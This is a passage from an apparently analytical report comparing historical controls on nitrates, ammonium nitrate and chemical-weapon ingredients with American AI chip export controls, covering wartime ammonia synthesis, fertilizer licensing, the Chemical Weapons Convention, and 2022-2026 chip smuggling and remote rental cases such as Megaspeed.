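Neither figure includes the time spent inventing the process. BASF needed four years and two months to get from Haber's apparatus to the Oppau plant, in peacetime and with some of the best industrial chemists in the world. If the blockade had begun in 1909, Germany would have had cyanamide and coke-oven ammonia but very little ability to turn either into acid. Bastias Saavedra repeats a common judgment that without synthetic nitrogen Germany would have run short of munitions and lost the war by 1915. Germany's seven-week stock makes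 that believable, although in the first year it was cyanamide that did much to prevent the shortage. Travis notes that munitions production relied heavily on cyanamide even after BASF began supplying acid.

### What farms gave up

Before the war, almost all of Germany's nitrogen went to farms. BASF's own history, *1914*, says that the company developed synthetic ammonia to feed a growing population, and that the government then gave it top priority as a source of explosives. Nikodem Caro, an inventor of the cyanamide process, asked for more electricity in 1914 to supply farmers, but much of the extra cyanamide went to make nitric acid instead. Farmers did not much like the cyanamide they got, because it was an unpleasant dust that they had no good way to spread. The first suitable machine appeared at the end of 1915.

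Germany's coke ovens, cyanamide works and Oppau plant could together supply about 107,000 tons of nitrogen a year at their prewar rates. Making explosives at the November 1914 rate used 37,000 tons a year. By this rough calculation, farmers had some 70,000 tons left in 1915, about a third of what Germany had used in 1913. New plants then added to the supply, but in the autumn of 1916 the army's new commanders called for arms production to double or triple, which used up much of the increase.

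German harvests fell steeply, and by official figures the grain crop of 1917 was roughly half that of 1913. The shortage of fertilizer was only one reason. Farms had also lost men and horses to the army, the blockade stopped imports of food and animal feed, and some farmers hid part of their crop from the authorities. The substitute saved the army but left civilians with less food, and hunger was one cause of the collapse of morale in 1918. The German government decided what to give up, and it gave up a necessity, whereas Mancur Olson argued that people in a shortage give up luxuries first.

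### The Allied buyers' pool

The blockade cut Chile off from Germany, which had taken a third of its nitrate exports in 1913, but the Allies soon bought more than Germany had. Exports peaked at almost 3 million tons during the war. By 1918 the United States was taking 57 percent of them.

Rising demand strengthened the sellers' bargaining position. In September 1917 Page, the American ambassador in London, warned Washington of a "dangerous shortage" (*File No. 825.6374/39*). The Allied governments, and even departments of the same government, were bidding against one another. Page reported a British proposal that they buy Chile's entire output for 1918 through a single body in London. A week later he sent the draft plan (*File No. 825.6374/41*). He also passed on Britain's request that the United States stop all private buying before announcing that it was joining, so that speculators and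 German agents could not corner the stocks.

The final agreement appears in a December telegram from the US consul general in London, Skinner (1917), in *File No. 825.6374/64*. It created the Nitrate of Soda Executive, in which Britain, France, Italy, Russia and the United States had one vote each. Each government stated what it needed, and its share was:

share = its own need ÷ the total need of all members

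Explosives took priority over all other needs. Members could sell to neutral countries only where the blockade policy allowed, and they had to stop their own citizens from buying through any other channel.

A single buyer could also pay less. On an open market, every plant receives the price needed to keep the most expensive one running. Skinner reported in *File No. 825.6374/51* that the British members wanted to encourage the greatest possible output at "fair prices varying with local cost of production", meaning they would pay high-cost plants more without raising the price for every plant.

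The buyers also had leverage over Chile because its nitrate works ran on imported fuel. The United States promised to send as much fuel oil as it could, according to the U.S. State Department's *File No. 825.6374/54a*, and Britain offered up to 300,000 tons of coal if the Americans supplied the oil. Washington also used oil as leverage in its talks with Chile over the German-owned nitrate works there. In *File No. 825.6374/65* (1917), it reserved the right to handle those talks alone, though any nitrate it obtained would go into the pool.

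The members did not fully trust each other. Britain had bought 425,000 tons for itself before the pool formally existed, as Skinner told Washington in *File No. 825.6374/53*. The United States refused to finance the scheme or to carry nitrate across the Atlantic for others. It wanted 100,000 tons for its farmers and got at least 79,000.

Prices suggest that the pool worked. Nitrate cost $66 a ton in 1917 and stayed near that level until the armistice (González Miranda, Calderón Gajardo and Artaza Barrios, 2016, *El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile*). In 1920, when the buyers were competing again, it reached $86.50. This evidence is thin, because shipping and general inflation also affected the price. The pool protected the Allies from the monopolist and from bidding against one another, but it did nothing to Germany beyond what the blockade was already doing.

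### How the process spread

The Allied governments also wanted to make synthetic ammonia themselves. They could read BASF's patents and, during the war, use them without BASF's permission, but the patents left out how to make a catalyst that lasted or a converter that did not burst.

In June 1916 the US Congress voted $20 million for nitrate production, and the government built two plants near Muscle Shoals, Alabama. One used an American variant of Haber's process for synthetic ammonia, with a lower pressure and a different catalyst. It cost about $13 million and never worked properly. The other, several times larger, used the cyanamide process, which American companies already understood. It worked, but was ready only as the war ended and then stood idle. American shells depended on Chilean nitrate throughout the war. A private company opened the first commercially successful American synthetic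 ammonia plant at Syracuse, New York, in 1921.

In 1918 Britain chose Billingham, in northeast England, as the site for a plant, but it dropped the project at the armistice. In 1919 British chemists and engineers inspected BASF's plant at Oppau, then under French occupation. The staff shut down the machinery and covered the dials, and thieves broke into the railway car carrying the visitors' papers home. The chemical company Brunner Mond took over the Billingham site and bought information from two engineers who had worked at Oppau. It made its first ammonia there in December 1924.

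France had leverage at the peace talks. Bosch persuaded the French not to insist on closing Oppau and Leuna, but in return he had to let them use the ammonia patents, according to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*. BASF also agreed to help build a plant, but the French parliament argued for years about whether the state should own it, and production at Toulouse did not begin until 1927.

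| Country | Starting point | First lasting production | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Haber's demonstration, July 1909 | Oppau, September 1913 | 4 years 2 months |
| United States | Vote in Congress, June 1916 | Syracuse, 1921 | About 5 years |
| Britain | Choice of Billingham, 1918 | Billingham, December 1924 | Over 6 years |
| France | Agreement with BASF, November 1919 | Toulouse, 1927 | About 8 years |
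| Japan | Purchase of Italian rights, 1921 | Nobeoka, 1923 | About 2 years |

The country with the best access to BASF's methods took the longest. Neither France nor Britain was in a hurry after 1918, because both could buy Chilean nitrate. These intervals are therefore weak evidence of how fast they could have moved under a blockade. Secrecy still delayed them. Travis writes that nobody else matched the German achievement during the war, though Allied governments had strong reasons to try.

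Rival processes finally ended BASF's control over synthetic ammonia. Georges Claude in France designed equipment for pressures of about 1,000 atmospheres, and Luigi Casale and Giacomo Fauser in Italy designed their own. All three were willing to sell. The Japanese industrialist Shitagau Noguchi bought Casale's process and had a plant running two years later. By the end of the 1920s, any industrial country with money could make synthetic ammonia.

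### What ended Chile's position

Many Chileans expected German farmers to buy Chilean nitrate again after the war. An anonymous Chilean book of 1918 mocked Alejandro Bertrand, an expert on fertilizer markets who had been warning about synthetic nitrogen since before 1914. In 1919 a government commission toured the nitrate provinces and was confident afterward. But that year exports fell to a quarter of the 1918 volume, because the armies had stopped buying and Germany now had its own supply. González Miranda and colleagues consider this the real turning point, ten years before the date most historians give. They quote the economist Jorge Ahumada, who wrote that by 1922 the Germans were selling synthetic nitrate for less than natural nitrate.

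Chile recovered some of its sales in the late 1920s, but at lower prices. Ammonium sulfate had never been a perfect substitute for nitrate, which acts faster on crops. But in 1928 synthetic nitrate of the same kind as Chile's came on the market, and the Depression followed. Rodriguez Morales (2026) reports in *From Boom to Bust* that prices fell by more than 90 percent and that over 200 nitrate works closed. Those closures must span a long period, because Carrera Galleguillos counts 137 plants in 1914. According to Harris, Chile's share of world nitrate had fallen to about 20 percent by 1930. By 1933 the value of Chile's production was 16 percent of its 1913 level, according to González Miranda and colleagues.

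The producers tried cartels again, this time with their competitors, and in 1929 reached an agreement with the leading synthetic firms of Germany, Britain and Norway. A wider pact among European producers followed in 1930 but collapsed in 1931, when capacity far exceeded demand. The Chilean state and the big producers merged most of the industry into one company, Cosach, whose purpose *Time* described as a pooled battle against synthetic nitrates. President Arturo Alessandri ordered its liquidation in 1933. The European producers revived their pact, and by the mid-1930s Chile again had a quota in it, which lasted until war began in 1939. *Fertilizer for Victory* finds that the Chilean industry had recovered by then, with the United States as its main market. It remained a minor supplier, and others largely set the prices at which it sold.

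Rolf Lüders and Gert Wagner, whose work Harris discusses, argue that from 1910 Chile's export duty was too high for a country losing its monopoly, and that a lower one might have saved the nitrate industry. Harris doubts this because the firms had invested little for twenty years and might simply have kept the money. The duty was also too small for its removal to make a lasting difference. It was a little under a fifth of the price in 1917, and a larger share in peacetime, when nitrate was cheaper. Abolishing it would have helped for a few years but could not have offset the later fall in prices. Chile gave up the duty when it created Cosach, and sales kept falling, though any policy would have looked bad in 1931.

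The war better explains how quickly Germany replaced Chilean nitrate. Before it began, BASF planned to make 130,000 tons of ammonium sulfate a year at Oppau by the end of 1915, containing about 27,000 tons of nitrogen. By the autumn of 1918, Oppau and Leuna were producing nitrogen at a rate of 195,000 tons a year, about seven times the planned amount, and the state had helped pay for the expansion. Without the blockade, Chile might have kept its German customers well into the 1920s.

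The lower cost of synthesis did more to displace Chilean nitrate than either the blockade or the duty and the cartels. Most of America's wartime potash plants closed once cheaper German potash returned, but the synthetic plants at Oppau and Leuna took Chile's market even after Chilean nitrate returned. Companies and governments that had never lost access to Chile then built synthetic plants as well. The blockade brought the change forward by perhaps ten years, and the duty and the cartels left Chile less able to respond to it.

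## Can licensing and inspection do better? Ammonium nitrate and chemical-weapon ingredients

Once synthetic ammonia had spread, no government could withhold nitrates by controlling the territory they came from. Ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer and mining explosive, also became the main ingredient of many terrorist bombs. Governments have tried to keep it from bombers by licensing buyers, monitoring trade and sometimes banning it. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are similarly hard to control because industry uses them too, but nearly every state has agreed to give up the weapons themselves.

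### Northern Ireland after 1972

In the first five months of 1972, terrorists in Northern Ireland used about 19,000 pounds of explosives. David Howell, a junior minister, told the House of Commons that two-thirds of it was ammonium nitrate or sodium chlorate, a weedkiller (Hansard 1972). From June 1 nobody could make, sell or buy either chemical without a license, and a month later possession became an offense too. Farmers could switch to another fertilizer that cost about £2 a ton more.

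Members of Parliament supported the order but doubted it would work, because the chemicals were still on sale in Great Britain and the Republic of Ireland. One compared it to pub closing time, which does not stop a man who wants a drink. Enoch Powell called it "pathetic" and said the violence came from the bombers' hope of political success. The Republic closed one of these gaps that August with its *Explosives (Ammonium Nitrate and Sodium Chlorate) Order, 1972*.

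The table uses official figures from Hansard (1981).

| Year | Explosions | Explosives used (pounds) | Average per explosion (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1,022 | 10,972 | 11 |
| 1972 | 1,382 | 47,462 | 34 |
| 1973 | 978 | 47,472 | 49 |
| 1974 | 685 | 46,435 | 68 |
| 1975 | 399 | 13,753 | 34 |
| 1976 | 766 | 17,596 | 23 |
| 1977 | 366 | 2,839 | 8 |

If Howell's figure is comparable with the yearly total, bombers used about 3,700 pounds a month before the debate in early June 1972 and 4,200 a month for the rest of the year. Over the next two years the number of explosions halved, but the average bomb doubled in size. Weight is only a rough guide to damage, because some explosives are stronger than others. The drop in 1975 coincided with an IRA ceasefire.

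Howell had expected the bombers to turn to other substances. *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, concludes that they did, and that under controls on individual chemicals the Provisional IRA was able to change its tactics and keep causing as much damage. The British government widened the rules only in December 1996, with the Northern Ireland Office's *Explosives (Amendment) Regulations (Northern Ireland) 1996* (1996). In 2004 Irish officials were still considering whether to control certain blended fertilizers, according to a record of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2004).

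The bombing campaign ended with the political settlement of 1998. In the year to March 2026 the police found 1.3 kilograms of explosives and recorded no deaths from the conflict, but they recorded 19 bombing incidents, up from five the year before, according to PSNI's *Police Recorded Security Situation Statistics* (2026). Northern Ireland still licenses ammonium nitrate, which *Control of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland* places in the stricter of two tiers. Powell was largely right that politics mattered more than chemicals, although the settlement was not the one he wanted.

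### Afghanistan's ban and Pakistan's factories

Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertilizer by presidential decree on January 21, 2010. The decree covered importing, making, selling, using and storing it, and a World Trade Organization record, WTO (2020), lists the ban as still in force a decade later. But Afghanistan made almost no fertilizer. Its farmers mostly used urea, and its bomb makers relied on calcium ammonium nitrate from Pakistan, where it was legal.

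Pakistan banned exports of this fertilizer, so traders smuggled it. *Combating Terrorism* (2012), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, says officials inspected only a small share of the trucks at the two main crossings on a border of about 1,500 miles. More than 80 percent of the homemade explosive in Afghan bombs came from Pakistani fertilizer.

The number of bombs rose after the ban. According to a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing (2010), troops and police discovered more than 6,000 improvised explosive devices (IEDs) in 2009. By GAO's count, insurgents used about 16,500 against American forces in 2011, including those that troops found before they went off. These counts show that the ban failed to stop the bombing, but not that it made matters worse, because they may not cover the same things and the United States had sent many more troops in the meantime.

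The insurgents needed very little fertilizer. The US Defense Department estimated that as few as 240 American tons a year went into bombs, about 0.025 percent of what Pakistan's two factories could make. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops*, the attacks of 2012 used about 200 tons and coalition forces seized another 140. If all the seized fertilizer was meant for bombs, the troops stopped around 40 percent of the bomb makers' supply, a high rate for any smuggled good, and insurgents still carried out more than 14,500 attacks. Pakistan made about 600,000 tons a year, so a control that kept 99.9 percent of it away from bomb makers would still have left them 600 tons, three times what they used.

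Washington therefore asked Pakistan to stop making the fertilizer and switch to urea. A spokesman for Pakistan's agriculture ministry objected that this would cost the only manufacturer "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistani smugglers supplying Afghan bombmakers* (2010). That seems low for converting a fertilizer plant. But the United States spent $22.8 million on 110 devices that block remote-controlled bombs, and in April 2012 half of the devices were stuck in Pakistani customs at Karachi. Paying for the conversion might have been a bargain by comparison if it had worked, though experts at a Pentagon conference thought insurgents could easily switch to other common chemicals.

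### Global Shield

In November 2010 the World Customs Organization, Interpol and the UN drugs office began a program called Global Shield to follow trade in the main ingredients of homemade explosives. It now covers 13 chemicals, according to the WCO's *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) Programme Global Shield*. Legal trade continues as before, but each country names a contact who reports shipments every month, and customs officers use a shared system to warn one another about suspicious ones.

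According to the National Academies, customs services seized between 40 and 100 tons a year from 2011 to 2014, and about 544 tons in 2015. About 487 tons of the 2015 total was ammonium nitrate and urea, and most of the increase came from the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. These figures add up to at least 700 tons by the end of 2015, but a much later WCO statement gives a total of only "more than 580 tonnes" since 2010, so at least one set of numbers is unreliable.

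Seizures are also a poor measure of success, because they rise both when smuggling grows and when customs officers get better at catching it. The World Border Security Congress' *International Customs crackdown stops tonnes of dual-use materials* cites a count of 8,165 IED incidents in 91 countries between July 2022 and June 2024, which killed 13,757 people. Global Shield has probably prevented some attacks, but nobody has shown how many.

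### European licenses and bans

The European Union focused on retail sales. From September 2014, Regulation 98/2013 barred the general public from buying seven chemicals above set concentrations, unless a member state chose to license or register buyers. In 2017 the European Commission reported that the amount of these chemicals on the market had fallen and that shops were reporting more suspicious purchases, but it could not yet measure the effect on terrorism. Retailers had trouble telling which products the rules covered and which customers were exempt as professionals.

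Terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, and Manchester and London in 2017, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). The European Union replaced its earlier rules on the chemicals used to make such explosives with *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019). Its preamble states that the earlier rules had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring" these chemicals.

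The new regulation, which applied from February 2021, restricted two more chemicals, ammonium nitrate and sulfuric acid, EUbusiness reported. A government that issues licenses must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether something less dangerous would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record. Online marketplaces must report suspicious sales, according to a European Parliament summary. The Commission lists 16 member states that ban sales to the public outright and eight that license at least some of the chemicals. For the other three, it names only the national law.

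Farmers can still buy ammonium nitrate because they count as professional users. This exemption keeps the fertilizer trade going but depends on sellers knowing who is a farmer. In 2011 a Norwegian extremist obtained ammonium nitrate by pretending he needed it for farming, and his bomb in Oslo killed eight people. The Commission began evaluating the 2019 regulation in 2025.

### The American program that never started

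In April 1995 a truck bomb made with ammonium nitrate killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Congress waited until December 2007 to order the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of the chemical. The department's draft rule, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011), came almost four years later and would have made buyers and sellers register with the government.

The department never issued a final rule. By 2015 even the law's author, Representative Bennie Thompson, wanted the department to start over because "the marketplace has changed considerably", according to Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015). CISA, the agency now responsible, still describes the program as "proposed" on its page *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*.

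The department also asked the National Academies for the study they published in 2018. Their committee advised against controlling one chemical at a time. It listed 28 chemicals in three groups and put ammonium nitrate in the first. The second group includes saltpeter and sodium nitrate, which Chile once exported. The committee called it "displacement" when a control pushes terrorists toward another chemical, another kind of explosive or another weapon, such as a car or a knife. Most reported bombings in the United States already used commercial explosives, gunpowder or fireworks, which the proposed rule would not have covered.

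Federal rules covered factories, warehouses and bulk transport much better than shops and websites. The committee compared a ban on retail sales, a license, a register of purchases, and existing controls plus more training and reporting by shops. It could not identify a best option and had little evidence to use, since it found the effect of foreign programs "difficult to assess, let alone quantify". Australia, for example, began licensing ammonium nitrate in 2006 and has had few terrorist attacks, but it also passed other counterterrorism laws.

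American controls have weakened since the study. The government's authority over security at high-risk chemical plants, including those that stored ammonium nitrate, expired in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Prosecutors charged an associate with sending him ammonium nitrate. Britain tightened its controls in 2023 by bringing ammonium nitrate fertilizer under its licensing rules, according to *Background to the precursors regulations*, a guide from the fertilizer company Yara.

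### Iraq and the Australia Group

Most of the bombers in these cases needed no more than a few tons of fertilizer. A state that wants a chemical arsenal needs thousands of tons of ingredients, including some that few companies make, so it should be easier to stop.

In the early 1980s hardly any governments tried to control exports of chemical-weapon ingredients. Iraq, then at war with Iran, bought them from companies in Singapore, the Netherlands, Egypt, India and West Germany. In March 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iranian soldiers had been exposed to mustard gas and a nerve agent. Several Western governments began to require export licenses, but their lists differed, so a chemical that needed a license in one country could be freely available in another.

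Australia proposed aligning the lists, and in June 1985 representatives of 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels. The Australia Group, as they became known, now has 42 countries and the European Union as members. It has no treaty, inspectors or penalties. Members set a list of chemicals and equipment by consensus, and each then licenses its own exporters. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, who promise not to approve essentially the same sale without first consulting the member that refused. Members also require a license for unlisted goods when an exporter knows that the buyer wants them for weapons.

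The group came too late to stop Iraq. Iraq's output of chemical agents peaked in 1987 and 1988, and it later declared that it had made about 3,850 tons in all. It had also begun building plants to make its own ingredients, with equipment from West German firms. The Gulf War of 1991 and the UN inspections that followed did far more than export controls to end the program. Iraq still had more than 3,000 tons of ingredients after six years of controls, and the inspectors supervised their destruction.

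Courts sometimes punished the sellers, but only years later. In 2005 a Dutch court sentenced the trader Frans van Anraat to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes because he had supplied Iraq with an ingredient of mustard gas in the 1980s.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 and has 193 member states. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. Members may not make, hold or use chemical weapons, and they must declare and destroy any they have. The treaty counts every toxic chemical, and every ingredient of one, as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as treating water with chlorine, and in an amount that suits that purpose.

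The treaty sorts the chemicals that need routine checks into three lists, called schedules.

| Schedule | What it covers | Yearly amount a plant must declare | Yearly amount that allows inspection | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapon agents and their closest ingredients, with almost no other use | Nearly any | Nearly any | Between members only, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Ingredients with modest commercial use | Usually 1 ton | Usually 10 tons | Between members only |
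| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 30 tons | 200 tons | Non-members must certify the end use |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the declarations and sends inspectors. Before the pandemic, it carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, with nearly 5,000 plants open to inspection. A typical plant could expect an inspection about every 20 years, though inspectors visit the most sensitive sites far more often. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

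Eight states declared stockpiles totaling 72,304 tons of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017. The United States finished on July 7, 2023, at a depot in Kentucky, 16 years after the treaty's original deadline. The OPCW watched the destruction and confirmed that no declared stockpile remained.

### Aum Shinrikyo and Syria

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring thousands. Japan had belonged to the Australia Group from the start, but the group's controls apply to exports, and the cult bought its chemicals at home through companies it owned. The treaty was not yet in force, and its inspections mainly concern declared factories anyway. The treaty also requires members to make its prohibitions part of their criminal law, which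 is more useful against a group like Aum. Japan passed a law against sarin within weeks of the Tokyo attack.

The cult had money, trained chemists and a factory built to produce tons of sarin, but it made only small, impure batches. Trouble making the sarin limited the deaths more than any trouble buying the ingredients.

Syria imported much of what its weapons program needed. In July 2014 the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that British companies had exported several hundred tons of chemicals to Syria between 1983 and 1986, and that these had probably been used to make nerve agents. Around 2000, after 15 years of the Australia Group, US intelligence still described Syria as dependent on foreign suppliers. Export controls had apparently kept Syria from becoming self-sufficient, or at least had not pushed it to become so, but they did not prevent it from building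 an arsenal.

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400, in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure from Russia. It declared about 1,300 tons of agents and ingredients, and contractors and foreign governments had destroyed all of it by January 2016.

Syria had not declared everything. Investigators blamed its air force for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and for several chlorine attacks, including one at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, because cities need it to treat drinking water. Some exports also got past trade controls. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of shipping 168 tons of a common solvent to Syria and Lebanon without the required licenses. After Bashar al-Assad's government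 fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might be linked to the program, several times the number Assad had declared.

### Controlling ingredients or banning the weapon?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which cites these controls as a precedent for chips, credits export controls with helping to keep chemical catastrophes rare. But the United States and Russia held about 94 percent of the declared chemical weapons stockpiles, and neither needed imported ingredients. They gave up their weapons through agreements with each other and then the treaty. They also had little use for the weapons, because gas is far less effective against troops with masks and suits, and both countries had nuclear weapons. Congress had ordered in 1985 that the older American stocks be destroyed.

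Export controls mattered more for poorer states. The controls raised prices, forced buyers to use brokers and gave intelligence agencies transactions to track. Iraq and Syria still built chemical arsenals, so the controls delayed them at best, and nobody knows how many other governments were deterred.

The ban made the controls easier to run. A government that refuses to sell an ingredient for nerve gas can cite a rule the buyer has probably accepted too. Treaty members can trade with one another in chemicals they may not sell to outsiders, which gave countries with chemical industries a commercial reason to join. American chemical companies supported ratification partly because they feared losing sales if the United States stayed out. The Australia Group has less legitimacy. Iran and other developing countries have long complained that its members restrict trade even with states that have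 joined the treaty.

World trade in chemicals was worth $2.39 trillion in 2022, according to the Stimson Center's *Strengthening Global Customs to Prevent Chemical Diversion*, and no inspectorate could check more than a small fraction of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on most governments not wanting the weapons, which lets inspectors and intelligence agencies concentrate on the few that might. Ammonium nitrate controls have no such advantage, because bombers are already willing to break the law against murder. A law against buying fertilizer affects them only if a seller, a customs officer or a neighbor notices.

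## Are chip controls leaking, and are substitutes arriving? 2022 to 2026

American chip controls work much like the Australia Group's controls on chemicals. Both require exporters to get licenses and depend heavily on buyers telling the truth about who will use the goods. Chinese companies have got around the chip controls in two ways. Some use chips smuggled into China in violation of American law. Others rent chips in third countries and use them over a network, which was generally legal until November 2026. China also makes its own AI chips, but far fewer than its companies want.

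### Smuggling through third countries

Nvidia's chips are usually sold several times. Server makers such as Super Micro and Gigabyte build them into servers and sell those to cloud companies and resellers, some of which sell them again. Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand could buy the chips without a license unless its parent company was in China or another embargoed country. A smuggler therefore needed a firm in one of the three Southeast Asian countries, a believable order and someone to ship the servers on to China. For most of this period, Chinese customs officers had no reason to stop the shipments.

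Trade statistics show signs of chip smuggling through Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Shippers who lied to Malaysian customs but not to Chinese customs would produce such a gap. However, not every server contains AI chips, and honest differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through a third port might also produce the gap.

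*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes for restricted chips into China, including one through Chinese universities and another through transshipment in Southeast Asia. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, also reported purchases by universities on a US blacklist. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, Gigabyte said it had recorded the server as a shipment to Malaysia.

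Courts have confirmed only a small part of what investigators and journalists allege. The table groups the main cases by legal status.

| Case | What it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia chips | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Super Micro co-founder | Servers sent to China through Southeast Asia | US prosecutors charged him in March 2026 |
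| Head of Aperia, a Singapore cloud company | Running a smuggling operation | He has pleaded not guilty |
| A Chinese national | 917 servers | Charged |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Some of its 136,000 chips | Criminal investigation; the company denies smuggling |
| Moonshot AI, China | Renting banned servers inside China | Reported from financing documents, which Moonshot disputes |

*Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware) reports the charge over the 917 servers, and *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes several of the others. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, sees a common pattern in which a little-known company orders many more chips than its business seems to need and gets them anyway. In the Moonshot case, the documents describe servers that belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought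 them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller.

The Super Micro case is the largest to reach prosecutors. OBON, a Bangkok firm, reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. That estimate is about right. An eight-chip server costs roughly $300,000 and draws about 10 kilowatts, so $2.5 billion buys some 8,300 servers, which draw 83 megawatts before cooling. The indictment does not name Super Micro as a defendant. It alleges that the conspirators set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If this is proven, counting servers in a warehouse is poor evidence that the chips are there.

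### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from legal rental. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its controls to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that a newly formed Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed three weeks later, and that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner four days after that. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but lenders supplied billions of dollars after Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, agreed to be its main customer.

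From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington agreed to allow those sales in December 2025.

Nvidia has given several accounts of where Megaspeed's chips are. In October 2025 a spokesman said Nvidia employees had visited that week and "found no evidence of diversion", according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. He called Megaspeed "a small commercial cloud". Late that year Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000, which were worth about $1.7 billion at Megaspeed's average price. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

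Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more Megaspeed warehouses. It has not said how many it found there, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company "counted every one". Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. An independent count of serial numbers would settle most of the dispute, but nobody has published one.

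Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). McGuire says the chips came from other Nvidia customers, potentially including Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres can buy AI chips without a license because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

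Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). This was his first acknowledgment that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He told senators that he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025, and he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

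Huang is more guarded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). He writes that Nvidia never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing this. These statements concern what Nvidia and Huang believed, so they could be true even if many chips reached China. McGuire's main complaint is that senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received and did not get a number.

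### Renting chips abroad

Megaspeed's main business was putting Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and renting them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was legal on paper, because such rentals were generally allowed as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was based in China. But Alibaba reportedly also lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, so legal ownership may not have meant much.

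A model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is as good as one trained on the same chips in Shanghai, so remote access leaves a gap in chip controls. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026 drew attention to this gap, and that American officials began to map how Chinese companies used it.

For Washington, chip rental is less harmful than smuggling in one respect. The owner can cut off a customer's access to rented chips, while smuggled chips keep working for years whatever the United States does next. Customers also cannot stockpile computing time as Dutch merchants stockpiled saltpeter, though they keep any models they have already trained.

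The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, uses this power. It applies even when a data center takes on Chinese customers long after buying its chips. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter export controls. But officials will judge license applications case by case, so the rule may reduce Chinese rentals of advanced chips without ending them.

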